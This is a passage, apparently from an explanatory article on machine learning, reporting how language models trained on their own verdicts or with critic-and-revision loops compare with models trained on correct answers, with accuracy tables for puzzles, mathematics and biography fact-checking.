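| No training | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Model's own verdicts | 8.4% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Model's own critique and revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, partly because its revisions often made correct solutions wrong. The largest scored within a point of what it reached when trained with correct answers. The table covers only one round of training, though, and this gap may widen with more. In a second round on harder puzzles, the 4B model reached 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with correct answers, widening its gap from about 6 points to 8.5.

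The gains were even smaller on ordinary mathematics, where the 4B model's score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Qi and colleagues suspect that a model judging its own open-ended solutions can't reliably tell a plausible argument from a correct one.

Training the model on its own verdicts raised its accuracy on a single attempt but left its chance of solving a puzzle within 32 attempts largely unchanged. Like Strozzi's self-trained generators, the model had become more likely to give solutions it could already find.

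### What training keeps and loses

Wu and Raghunathan measured how much of a loop's benefit remains after the loop is removed. They took a generator that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and continued training it inside the loop. The generator wrote a solution, revised it after receiving criticism, and earned a reward if the final answer was correct. The table shows the generator's combined accuracy on both groups of mathematics problems.

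| Generator's training | First draft | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, criticizing itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Accuracy rises by 19.6 points from the first draft in the top row to the final answer in the bottom row. Training alone accounts for 7.5 points, which a user would get from a single call. The other 12.1 points require running the loop at inference time too. Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve accuracy, so the generator had learned something from the criticism that it had not learned from being marked right or wrong.

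Training can also make a later loop less useful. At equal computation, revising solutions worked better than drawing new ones for the untrained generator and the one trained inside the loop, but worse for the generator trained only to be right the first time. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to the last generator never having learned to use feedback. A developer who plans to run a loop should therefore test the generator's revisions as well as its first drafts.

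A model trained with a loop mostly retains general lessons, such as where errors tend to occur and when a check is worth making, but not the evidence that the critic used. The best biographies in *RLAC* still contained three wrong claims each out of about 27, and a reader has no way to tell which three. Training used a fact checker to reduce such errors in general, but it could not check claims about people whom users would ask about later. Running the trained critic and the fact checker again on the finished biography could find some of the remaining errors, and the system could then correct or remove those sentences.
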